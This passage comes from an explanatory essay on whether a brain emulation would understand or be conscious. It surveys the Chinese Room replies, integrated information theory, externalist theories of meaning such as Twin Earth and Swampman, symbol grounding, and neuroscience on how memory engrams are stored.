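David Cole, a philosopher who developed this reply, asks what would happen if the conversation moved beyond restaurants. People outside the room might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would describe somebody other than Searle and express that person's memories and opinions. Searle's own memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If the program could also converse in Korean, with a different set of memories, there would seem to be a third person in the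 room.

Cole's point is especially persuasive for an emulation. An ordinary conversation program might describe a breakfast that a programmer made up, but an emulation of Lin would answer from her own stored memory. If anything here understands, the emulated Lin is the obvious candidate.

The virtual mind reply removes Searle's reason for denying that there is any understanding, which is that the man in the room doesn't notice it, but it doesn't show that understanding is present. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. His reaction is understandable, but it is another intuition about an unfamiliar case.

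### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, doubted that such intuitions are worth much. In a 1990 exchange with Searle in *Scientific American*, they imagined a critic who tests James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The demonstration fails because a hand moves a magnet far too slowly to produce visible light, and it seems convincing only to someone who doesn't know how light works.

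We know even less about how brains produce understanding. A man opening valves may be to Lin's brain what the waving hand is to a lamp. (The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the original room understands nothing, but they blamed the kind of computing it does. They thought that a network organised more like a brain could succeed.)

Searle replied with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each doing a small part of the work in parallel. He said that no one in the gym understands Chinese and that the group as a whole obviously doesn't either. Ned Block had described a similar case in 1978, in which everyone in China reproduces the activity of a brain by telephoning one another in the pattern in which its neurons fire. Block was mainly asking whether the nation as a whole could be in pain.

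Cole reverses the example by supposing that each of your neurons is conscious and knows that it receives chemicals and releases them to its neighbours. If someone told these neurons that together they understood English, they would wrongly find the idea absurd. The people in the gymnasium are in the same position, and so is anyone who imagines the scene from one person's viewpoint.

The comparison with light also has a weakness. Physicists keep Maxwell's theory despite the dark room because they have independent evidence for it. Functionalists have no such evidence that the right organisation always brings understanding. The luminous room is therefore a reason to distrust Searle's intuition, but not to accept the opposite one.

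### Storms, milk and sums

Searle saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nothing wet, a simulated fire will not burn down the neighbourhood, and simulated lactation produces no milk. Chalmers tried to answer the rainstorm example.

Arithmetic, like Chalmers's simulated computer, seems to be an exception. If the emulation of Lin adds up a restaurant bill correctly, the result is the actual total, and a customer could pay it. Games are similar. In the 1940s, Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. The person following it did not have to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols described a game, but an opponent who was checkmated still lost a real game.

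Searle argued that a simulated brain would not understand, even if understanding is more like a sum than a storm. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it prints "4", but it does not know that "4" means four, or that it means anything at all. The people who use the computer supply the meaning. On this view, a simulated sum is a sum for us because we read it as one, and the machine no more understands arithmetic than an abacus does.

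That is surely right about an adding machine, which can do nothing with the "4" except display it. An emulation of Lin could do much more. With a suitable body, it would hand over four coins for four dumplings, complain if only three arrived, and refuse to be persuaded that two and two make five. Functionalists think that knowing what "4" means consists of abilities like these. Searle would say that they are just more symbol manipulation, connected to motors.

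The comparison makes the disagreement more precise but can't settle it. We can identify milk without knowing where it came from, so we can check whether a process has produced any. To treat understanding in the same way, we would need to say what the brain produces besides the ability to infer, speak and act, which a faithful emulation would also have. One candidate is a connection with the outside world, which externalists emphasise. Another is conscious experience, which Searle came to rely on.

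### When the wiring of the computer matters

Searle never identified the causal powers that a computer lacks. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is an attempt to specify them for consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Its measure of integration is called phi.

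The basic idea is that a conscious system must act on itself as a whole. To test whether a system does, a theorist considers each way of cutting it into parts and asks how much the cut would change how the system affects itself. If some cut would change nothing, the system is really two systems, and no single experience belongs to both.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to pairs of small systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that fully reproduces the other's function. Findlay and colleagues find that the two can have different experiences, or that one can have experience while the other has next to none.

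A smaller example than theirs shows how this could happen. Two switches, A and B, are wired so that each copies the other's last position. If A is on and B is off, a moment later A is off and B is on. Cutting either wire would change what happens next, so the pair is integrated.

A computer can simulate the switches by storing the position of A in one memory cell and the position of B in another. At each step, the processor reads both cells and swaps their values. The simulation gets every step right, but the two cells never act on each other directly. They interact only through the processor, which reads and writes other cells in the same way when it runs a tax program. The theory applies to the machine's physical parts, which have the causal structure of a computer rather than that of two switches.

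Findlay and colleagues argue that this result holds whatever function the simulated system performs. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience. They analysed very small systems, but the reasoning extends to larger ones, because loading a model of Lin's brain into an ordinary computer would not rewire the processor.

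The conclusion applies to conventional computers, not to artificial brains in general. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have said that a neuromorphic device, whose physical parts connect and interact as neurons do, would be conscious if it were enough like a brain. An emulation might therefore have Lin's experiences on one machine and almost none on another, while saying the same things on both. For a builder who accepts the theory, the choice of hardware would matter as much as the accuracy of the scan.

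Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on a thought experiment in which neurons are gradually replaced to challenge integrated information theory's rejection of functionalism, although he does not dismiss the theory altogether. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that the theory seems to make a simple error-correcting circuit far more conscious than a person if the circuit is large enough. Tononi replied that a large, simple grid could indeed be conscious, and he did not think our reluctance to believe this counted against the theory.

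Another criticism, the unfolding argument, concerns evidence. For a network with feedback loops, we can build a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a given period. According to integrated information theory, the first may be conscious and the second is not. But both would give the same reports about their experience, so no experiment that relied on reports could show that the theory was right about them. Tononi's supporters answer that we should test the theory on ourselves, for example by comparing waking with dreamless sleep, and then extend it to other systems by inference. This is a reasonable way to begin, but applying the results to an emulation requires a large inference. When a brain falls asleep, its behaviour and physical structure change together, whereas an emulation would keep the brain's behaviour and change only the physical structure.

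### Living cells and mapmakers

Searle called his position biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version that gives more weight to being alive. He argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms and that computation may not be enough to produce it. Living cells constantly use energy to repair and rebuild themselves, and one of the brain's main jobs is to keep the body within survivable limits. In a simulation, a cell's energy supply is a number in a computer's memory, and nothing dies if that number falls to zero.

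An emulation could also simulate the cells' metabolism and the body's hormones, and let the simulated cells fail when their energy ran out. If life matters to consciousness because of how these processes regulate the brain, a sufficiently detailed emulation could reproduce the regulation, and a functionalist could accept much of Seth's view. If consciousness needs the actual turnover of matter and energy, adding detail to the software would not help. Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like.

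Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher known for his work on what it means for a physical system to compute, argues in *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) that a realistic simulation of a brain is unlikely to have a conscious mind like the original's. He also argues that the original person would not survive in it, which would be a problem even if the simulation were conscious.

Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness without appealing to biology. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings are not his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). The voltage in a chip varies continuously. According to Lerchner, describing the chip as computing requires someone to sort the voltages into a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1, and treat the letters as meaningful. He calls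 this person a mapmaker and says the mapmaker must already have experiences. Computation would then depend on experience and could not produce it. On this view, an artificial system could be conscious only because of what it was physically made of, and not because of its program.

Lerchner's argument goes further than the old worry that a wall could count as running any program. Even if Chalmers's conditions exclude the wall, Lerchner can say that someone still had to choose the chip's alphabet. But that choice is not entirely up to us. A transistor in a digital circuit responds in nearly the same way to a range of low voltages and in a different way to a range of high ones, whether or not anyone labels them. We choose which range to call "1", but the existence of two ranges with different effects on the next transistor is a physical fact, and functionalists need only facts of this sort.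 Neurons also turn continuous voltages into spikes without anyone having to interpret them.

*Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that machine consciousness must be possible because biological brains aren't magical. This objection is less effective against Lerchner than against someone who thinks only living things can be conscious. Lerchner could agree that brains aren't magical and still deny that running a program reproduces what they do.

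### Understanding without experience

The arguments from integrated information, from life and from the mapmaker are about consciousness. If they succeed, the emulated Lin has no experience of reading the story, or a very different one. To conclude that she doesn't know the man left without eating, we also need the premise that understanding requires consciousness.

Searle accepted that premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the meaning that words get from the people who use them from the intrinsic intentionality of a mind, and he identifies the intrinsic kind with conscious thought. By 2010 he was summarising the Chinese Room as an argument about "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this change. The original paper says that a computer's understanding is zero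 and hardly mentions experience. So Searle denies that the emulation would understand in any literal sense, but his best explanation comes from his later view of consciousness.

Integrated information theory can lead to the same result. Its supporters hold that a system's physical causal structure determines whether it has experience and what that experience is like. If the meaning of Lin's thoughts is part of what her experience is like, an ordinary computer running a perfect model of her brain would lack that meaning too. Findlay and colleagues, however, state their conclusion in terms of experience. A reader could accept their analysis, hold that understanding consists of inference and action, and conclude that the emulation would understand the story without experiencing anything.

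Some cases make this combination easier to take seriously. Suppose I ask you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say, "The sum of 5 and 7 is 12," but you consciously seemed to hear a question about 10 and 14. Your answer suggests that something in you understood my question, and that your experience had little to do with it. We also say that toddlers and dogs understand some words before we have settled what their experience is like.

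If real understanding requires conscious experience, as Searle holds, it is also hard to explain why human brains evolved it. Natural selection cannot favour one creature over another that behaves identically in every situation, even if only the first has conscious experience. Searle could reply that experience is how biology happens to produce the behaviour. That may be true of human brains, but it leaves open whether other systems could produce the same behaviour and knowledge in another way.

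In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 67% of the professional philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards Searle's view that the room does not understand Chinese, and about 18% favoured the view that it does. The question was about the room, not a simulated brain, so the Churchlands could have agreed with Searle about the room and still expected a good enough emulation to understand.

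The survey also included a question about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain. About 54% of respondents favoured "death" and about 27% favoured "survival". That question is about personal identity. A philosopher who thought Lin's emulation was a new person with Lin's memories would answer "death", but could consistently believe that the new person understood the hamburger story.

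## The case that meaning depends on history and surroundings

Functionalists think understanding depends on how a machine is organised, and Searle thought it depended on what the machine is made of. Externalists think neither is enough, because what a thought is about also depends on things like the substances the thinker has encountered or the people who taught her to talk.

### Two liquids called water

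Putnam (1973) asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its oceans is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. In the best-known version of the story, the year is 1750 and no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid consists of. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. Both say "Water is wet." (They can't be quite exact duplicates, since the human body is mostly water. Putnam had other examples, such as elms and beeches, that avoid this problem.)

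Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. People in 1750 used "water" for any stuff with the same hidden nature as the samples around them, whatever that nature turned out to be. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or heard of H2O. So two people can be alike in every internal respect and still mean different things by the same word.

Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge, extended the conclusion from words to thoughts. On this view, Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water, only similar beliefs about another liquid. Burge also argued that a thinker's community matters. In his example, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, a patient named Bert tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. This is false, because arthritis affects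 only the joints. But suppose Bert had grown up, with the same body and habits, among people who also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. His complaint might then be true, so it would express a different belief. Burge made the same argument about sofas and contracts.

Tim Crane objects that Bert would be disposed to do and say the same things in either community, so he has the same concept in both and has attached the wrong English word to it. This reply is plausible for Bert, who is confused, but less convincing for Oscar, who knows as much about water as anyone in 1750. In a 2009 poll of philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, about 51% favoured externalism and 20% favoured internalism, the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker.

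Suppose technicians could scan both Oscars. Leaving aside the water in their tissues, the two scans would produce identical files, and nobody could tell from the files which liquid either man had been talking about. According to *Downloading Hauskeller*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises a similar difficulty for uploading, that identical syntax does not guarantee identical semantics. The blogger accepts this for books, since the same sentence can mean different things when different people write it, but doubts that it applies to brains, because meaning originates there. The two Oscars are the best reason to think that it does apply to brains.

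But nobody could find the answer by examining Oscar's living brain either. If Putnam is right, Oscar thinks about H2O because of how his brain is related to the world, and an emulation related to the world in the right way could too. Externalists disagree about which relations matter, and in particular about whether they must lie in the past.

### A man with no past

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning reduces him to ashes in a swamp while, by coincidence, an exact physical replica of him forms nearby. The replica, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have, and his friends notice no difference. Davidson claimed that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes, because it never learned a word like "house" in a setting that could have given the word a meaning.

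We already classify some things by their cause. A surgeon could make a mark on your arm that matched a mosquito bite down to the last cell, but it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito caused it. Davidson thought that a belief about houses also needs the right sort of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he didn't explain why we should accept this for every thought.

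In *Duplicating Thoughts*, Ludwig (1996) separates the claim that Swampman can't remember Davidson's house from the claim that Swampman means nothing by "house". Everyone can agree on the first, because remembering requires a past, but the second doesn't follow from it. We pick up most of our vocabulary without explicit instruction. If learning a word is just a causal process that leaves us with the right verbal habits, Swampman is no worse off than we are, because it has those habits too.

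Ludwig then asks what would be true if he had come into existence a moment ago. He would have no parents, friends or training in philosophy, and most of his beliefs about his life would be false. But he can imagine this without obvious contradiction, and in the imagined case he still has his thoughts. He concludes that a duplicate *could* have thoughts, and that whether it *would* have them is an empirical question.

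This is a fair answer to Davidson's confidence, but imagining something without noticing a contradiction does not show that it is possible. In 1700, people could have imagined water that was not H2O, and if Putnam is right, such water is impossible.

### What a thought is for

The most developed explanation of why history might matter is teleosemantics, which ties the content of a mental state to its biological function. It is partly an attempt to explain mistakes. Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her state were about whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or small fox", and she would be right. Teleosemanticists say that the state is *for* cats, so she is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they usually hold that a thing's function depends on what it or earlier things of its type were selected to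 do. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts survived and spread by pumping it.

Fred Dretske holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how a signal is used. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving in response helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so on her account the splash means danger. Millikan applies the same analysis within a single brain, where one part produces a signal and another acts on it.

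Teleosemanticists say that learning can also create functions, since evolution did not give anyone a concept of sofas. Suppose a woman called Iris thinks that water is wet. On this account, her brain kept the state she uses to think about water because it helped her to drink, wash and keep her shoes dry.

Swampman's states have no such history, so on the standard version of the theory they are not about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the intuition is wrong, like the intuition that there could be water without H2O. David Papineau says the intuition doesn't matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of thought in the actual world, where Swampman doesn't exist. His reply would help less with emulations, because people may one day build them.

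Some philosophers weaken the historical requirement. Bence Nanay ties a trait's function to what *would* help the organism, so Swampman could have functions from the start. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. But he also counts past contributions to a system's own survival as a source of functions, which suggests that Swampman could acquire content after finding food and avoiding traffic for a while.

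### Why a scanner is not a bolt of lightning

An emulation of Iris would differ from Swampman because it would have its states as a result of Iris having hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the story stipulates that Swampman is not "copied from Davidson by a machine", and Ludwig's duplicate appears by chance or through a process that has nothing to do with him.

Under Millikan's theory, content might survive the copying, because she allows that a new item can derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Applying this to brain scans is an extrapolation. The argument would be that Iris's brain kept her "water" state because it helped her deal with water, and that the scanner and the software that builds the model have the function of reproducing such states, along with their connections to the rest of the system. The emulation would then have its "water"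 state because Iris's worked, and the copy would have the same function as the original. Similarly, a photocopy of a map of Oslo is a map of Oslo, but a coffee stain that happened to dry in the same pattern would not be.

Copying alone can't be enough, since a photograph of a heart does not have the function of pumping blood. A scan sitting in storage is like the photograph. A running emulation has a better claim, because a copied visual system would produce its "water" state and copied motor areas would act on it, and Millikan requires both.

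The emulation's states can have functions besides the ones its makers want them to have, just as the heart of a cow kept for milk still has the function of pumping blood. A critic might also object that if a company built the emulation to entertain customers, perhaps its "water" state is just for sounding like Iris, but the state could have that function and others too.

If functions do carry over, a slightly flawed copy could keep more of the original's content than functionalists would allow. Suppose an error in the scan makes the emulation call petrol "water". Functionalists would have to work out the content of the state behind the word from the role it plays now, whereas teleosemanticists could say the state is still about water and is malfunctioning.

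Language provides a more familiar case of inherited meaning. Most of us learned the name "Aristotle" from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to the man himself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's argument that texts produced by language models can refer to things because the models inherit reference from the human writing in their training data. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that reference also needs a speaker's intention. That objection applies less to an emulation, which would copy whatever in Iris's brain made up her intentions. Someone could still deny that a copied intention is a real one, but this would be Searle's objection to simulated brains, which externalism doesn't strengthen.

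### "Water is wet", four times

The theories disagree most clearly when we apply them to the same thought in different settings. Iris thinks "Water is wet" while washing up. Technicians then scan her brain and start an emulation, which has cameras and a microphone and talks to people on Earth. Later they move the emulation to a virtual world, where it lives for years among simulated lakes and taps without knowing they are simulated. Finally, a random fault fills another computer's memory with exactly the data the emulation started with. That computer has the same kind of cameras and microphone as the emulation had at first, but nobody copied its program from Iris.

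Ludwig distinguishes externalists who appeal to a thinker's past from those who appeal to her linguistic community or her present surroundings. The table shows what each "water" thought is about under these views, and under teleosemantics and internalism.

| View | Iris | New emulation on Earth | After years in the virtual world | Chance program on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history (Davidson) | H2O | H2O if it inherits Iris's history; otherwise nothing yet | Increasingly, simulated water | Nothing at first |
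| Teleosemantics (Millikan, Dretske) | H2O | H2O if copying passes on functions; otherwise nothing yet | Simulated water, if learning has given the state a new function | Nothing at first |
| Community (Burge) | H2O | H2O, because it defers to English speakers | Depends on whose usage it now defers to | H2O, once it belongs to an English-speaking community |
| Present surroundings | H2O | H2O | Simulated water, from the day it arrives | H2O |
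| Internalism | Content fixed inside Iris | Same as Iris | Same, if its concept of water hasn't changed | Same as Iris |

The new emulation and the chance program are identical in every bit, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. Someone who thinks only one has thoughts about water would have to check how each was made. In practice this would be easy, because the chance program will never exist. The lowest storage estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues quote for a human brain is 5 × 10^15 bits, and the chance of a random fault producing one particular file of that size is one in a number with about 1.5 quadrillion digits.

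The virtual world is a more realistic problem. Externalists discuss a similar case in which someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge thinks the person's thoughts would usually change only gradually, as she became committed to the new things around her. If the same is true of the emulation, on its first day it looks at a simulated glass, thinks "That's water", and is wrong. Years later it thinks the same words about the same glass and is right, because the thought is now about the simulated stuff. It would never notice the change. The philosopher Paul Boghossian uses cases like this to argue that externalists can't explain how we know our own thoughts.

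Teleosemanticists could describe this as a change of function. Penguins' flippers evolved from limbs selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. After enough years in the virtual world, the emulation might keep its "water" state only because the state helps it deal with simulated taps.

That would require an emulation that can learn. If its synapses never changed, its "water" state could not acquire a new function through learning, and the emulation might go on thinking about H2O indefinitely in a place that contained none. A chance program with fixed synapses could never gain any content through learning.

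The view that only present surroundings matter has the strangest implication, which is that the technicians could change what the emulation is thinking about by swapping one cable for another. It seems much more likely that the emulation would have false beliefs for a while. If it knew that the world was virtual, its thoughts might not change at all. People who play video games call the blue areas "water" for years and still mean H2O when they ask for a glass of water.

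Thoughts about oneself are an exception to the table. Ludwig points out that on any of these theories, a duplicate's thoughts containing "I" are about the duplicate. So if Iris and the emulation both thought "I like water", each would be thinking about a different individual, even if they meant the same liquid by "water".

### What the copies share

Internalists think this account leaves out what matters most for understanding. When Iris knocks over a glass of water, she expects the carpet to get wet and looks for a towel. The emulation and the chance program would draw the same conclusion and look for a towel too. Internalists explain this by *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside a thinker and so is the same in exact duplicates. Jerry Fodor described it as a rule that takes a setting and gives a thought about something in that setting. In Iris's case, the rule gives a thought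 about H2O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out the main argument for narrow content. Beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, which is what they represent about the world. But distant things can affect what people do only by affecting what is inside them, so exact duplicates in the same setting would do the same things. If content explains behaviour, duplicates must therefore share some content.

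Burge replies that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. We would distinguish a heart from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap one for the other. This example shows that classifying by surroundings can be legitimate, but not that classifying by inner workings is useless, since a surgeon would want to know that the two organs pump equally well.

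Narrow content also explains how people can have concepts of things that don't exist. Gabriel Segal points out that people had concepts of witches and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. They reasoned with these concepts and acted on their conclusions, although neither witches nor phlogiston existed to give the concepts their content.

Twin Earth may also affect fewer concepts than it first seems to. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers accepts that two speakers who are alike inside could refer to different things by "water". He argues that this isn't true of "zero", at least when a speaker isn't relying on other people to fix the word's meaning, and that "friend", "cause" and "and" don't seem to vary in this way either. An emulation could understand arithmetic, or that a friend had let it down, whatever liquid its word "water" referred to.

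Twins in Chalmers's sense must have the same functional organisation and conscious experiences, but they don't have to be physically alike. An emulation could therefore be Iris's twin if it had the same conscious experiences.

Chalmers also discusses an example by Justin Fisher that challenges internalism. Fisher imagines one species whose brains work normally only because cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second, and another whose brains work normally only without these rays. At some instant, a brain from each species could be in exactly the same physical state while one creature is driving and the other is playing the saxophone. It is hard to believe they would be having the same thoughts.

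In response, Chalmers says that duplicates must share their dispositions to move from one state to the next, as well as their present state. A brain scan records a single moment, so even if internalists are right, what an emulation was thinking would depend on its update rules as well as on the scan.

Narrow content would be enough to explain what an emulation infers and what it tries to do, but not to determine whether its statements are true. Suppose an engineer on Earth asks the emulation in the virtual world whether the tank contains water. It checks the only tank it can see, which is virtual, and says yes. We could understand its reasoning perfectly and still be wrong to rely on the answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes a similar choice for researchers who want to read an AI system's thoughts from its internal states. They can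 take the system's surroundings into account or consider only narrow content.

### Senses and bodies

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each meaningless word defined only by other meaningless words. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to connect to the world through an ability to recognise the things they stand for.

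Iris's brain learned to recognise water by seeing and touching it, and an emulation of her would have copies of the circuits that do the recognising, so it would not have to start from dictionary definitions. Searle answered an earlier proposal of this kind by saying that signals from a robot's camera would only be more symbols, but he would have to explain why signals from an eye are any different.

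Even with a camera, it is unclear exactly what the emulation is thinking about. Light from a lake changes the voltages in the camera's sensor, and software turns them into spikes in a simulated optic nerve. The lake, the voltages and the spikes all help cause the emulation's "water" state, so a simple causal theory can't explain why the state is about the lake and not the voltages. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) argues that there are always too many causal chains, and that speakers' intentions have to select the right one.

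Dretske tried to solve the problem by appealing to learning. Iris can learn to detect water by its sound or by reading a gauge, and she could keep adding methods with no fixed limit. These methods have water in common, not some pattern of light. Other philosophers dispute whether this solution works. If it does, an emulation that could still learn would pass Dretske's test in its own right, while one with fixed synapses would depend on what Iris had learned before the scan.

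People who think that knowledge needs a body usually think a camera would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation could manage with a generic body or would need a close copy of the original one. They note in favour of a close copy that motor skills are adjusted to the size and weight of a person's own limbs, and that hormones constantly influence mood and drives. But a generic body might be enough, since people lose limbs and organs, or receive cochlear implants, without losing their memories. The brain's sensory and motor areas are also laid out in orderly maps, which would help engineers to connect a new body.

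These arguments are mainly about memory and identity, but they also suggest that some kinds of knowledge depend on the body more than others. A person who loses both hands still knows that water is wet. Knowing how to swim depends more on the body, and an emulation given heavier arms might sink until it had practised. Thirst is an intermediate case. An emulation without it would still know that people drink water and could explain why, but would have lost one of the connections between thinking about water and reaching for a glass. A simulated body could restore that connection if it included the relevant hormones.

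According to Conscious Entities, Hauskeller goes further and argues that our mental life depends on the whole body. He suggests that the brain may be like a window, which can spoil the view when it is dirty but doesn't produce what lies outside. The blogger objects that a blow to the head stops a person thinking, whereas covering a window doesn't stop what is happening in the street. That is a good objection to the window comparison, but the body could still hold some of what a person has learned. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people adapt to their own limbs partly through changes in the spinal cord. A scan that stopped at the base of the skull would therefore miss part of what Iris learned about swimming.

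## Whether knowledge can be recovered from brain structure

Suppose Iris memorised the code to a storeroom, 4719, a year ago and never told anyone. Functionalists would expect a faithful emulation of her brain to know the code, while Searle would expect it to type the right digits without knowing the code. Both assume that the scan captured what she had learned. If the scan missed whatever distinguishes her brain from that of someone who learned 4791, the emulation would be unable to open the storeroom on either view.

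Long-term memories almost certainly depend on lasting physical changes in the brain. Neuroscientists disagree about which changes matter. Nobody is known to have read a memory from a scan without already knowing its content.

### Memories that survive silence

Long-term memory doesn't seem to depend on ongoing electrical activity, which a scan of dead tissue would miss. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes with long-term memories and personality largely intact. *Structural brain preservation* cites these operations as evidence, along with avalanche survivors whose chilled brains went without blood flow for long periods. Short-term recall is more likely to depend on ongoing activity, so a scan might capture the storeroom code but lose a phone number that Iris had heard a moment before.

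Long-term memories don't seem to need a constant supply of new proteins either. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or shortly after training, but have no effect on recall if it receives them six or more days later (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *What are memories made of?*, 2025).

In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after being frozen and revived. Nobody has independently replicated this, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors carried out the experiment. The worm has only about 300 neurons.

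These findings suggest that something durable in the tissue holds the memory, but they don't show that a microscope can see it. A revived worm still has all its molecules, whereas an emulation has only what the scan recorded. Dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron's input branches, illustrate the difficulty. They carry most of the excitatory synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue is rewarmed. A scan of the cold tissue would show no spines, although something there must still mark where they belong.

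### A memory that mice could not recall

After strong activity, a neuron briefly switches on a gene called Fos. Neuroscientists have engineered mice in which switching on Fos also makes the neuron produce a coloured marker or a light-sensitive protein, but only during a period the experimenters choose. If a mouse learns something in that period, the neurons active at the time stay labelled, and researchers call them engram cells. If the label is the light-sensitive protein, researchers can later activate the cells by shining light into the brain.

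In 2015, researchers at MIT used this method to separate the strength of synapses from the pattern of connections. They put mice in a box, gave them electric shocks to the feet, and immediately afterward injected some of them with anisomycin, which blocks protein production. A normal mouse freezes in fear when it returns to such a box the next day, but the injected mice had amnesia for the box and froze much less.

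A day after training, engram cells had stronger synapses and more spines than neighbouring cells in the untreated mice, but not in the amnesic mice. In both groups, however, engram cells in one part of the hippocampus were more likely to connect to engram cells in the next part than to other cells there.

The researchers then moved the mice to a different box that neither group had reason to fear and switched on the engram cells with light. The amnesic mice froze as much as the untreated ones. When the amnesic mice returned to the original box the next day, without the light, they still had amnesia. Mice that had learned about a box without being shocked didn't freeze when the light came on, so the light itself was not frightening.

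The MIT team proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses allow the animal to retrieve it. *What is memory?*, a 2016 review, explains that the drug prevents synapses from strengthening, but new connections could persist at ordinary strength. Researchers call engrams in this condition silent. According to *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, raising the level of one enzyme can make silent engram cells active again and give them more spines.

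Ordinary forgetting may be similar. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* reports that mice that had forgotten an object after two weeks had fewer and smaller spines on their engram cells. The researchers think this forgetting is reversible. A scan might therefore contain memories that the person could no longer recall.

If the MIT team is right, an accurate connectome might preserve Iris's memory of the code even if it recorded the strengths of her synapses badly. But like the amnesic mice, her emulation would then store the memory without being able to recall it. To use what it stored, it would probably need accurate synaptic strengths as well.

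Freezing is a crude measure of memory, however, because it shows that activating the cells caused fear but not how much of the box the mouse remembered. The researchers also detected connections by stimulating one group of cells and recording electrical responses in the other, so it is unclear whether the same pattern would be visible in an image.

### An engram under the electron microscope

In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained mice with shocks in an unfamiliar box. They used Fos to label the active neurons with an enzyme that shows up as a stain under an electron microscope. A week later, they imaged the area where output fibres (axons) from one part of the hippocampus, CA3, meet the neurons of the next, CA1. Each block of tissue was about a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre and contained roughly 200,000 synapses.

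Uytiepo and colleagues found that the labelled cells had no strong preference for connecting to one another. About 85% of the terminals on labelled axons contacted unlabelled cells, and the unlabelled axons had much the same pattern of connections. If neurons that fire together wire together, as a classic theory holds, the labelled cells should have connected mainly to one another.

The labelled axons also had about 1.6 times as many multisynaptic boutons, which are terminals that contact several spines at once. The median spine they contacted was about 1.3 times as large. Both changes occurred whether or not the receiving cell carried the label, and neither appeared in mice that had explored the same box without shocks. These comparisons come from only three trained mice and two controls.

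The MIT result could still be correct, because that team studied a different pathway one day after learning. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that preferential wiring may come first and other changes later, in which case the visible signs of a memory would depend on its age.

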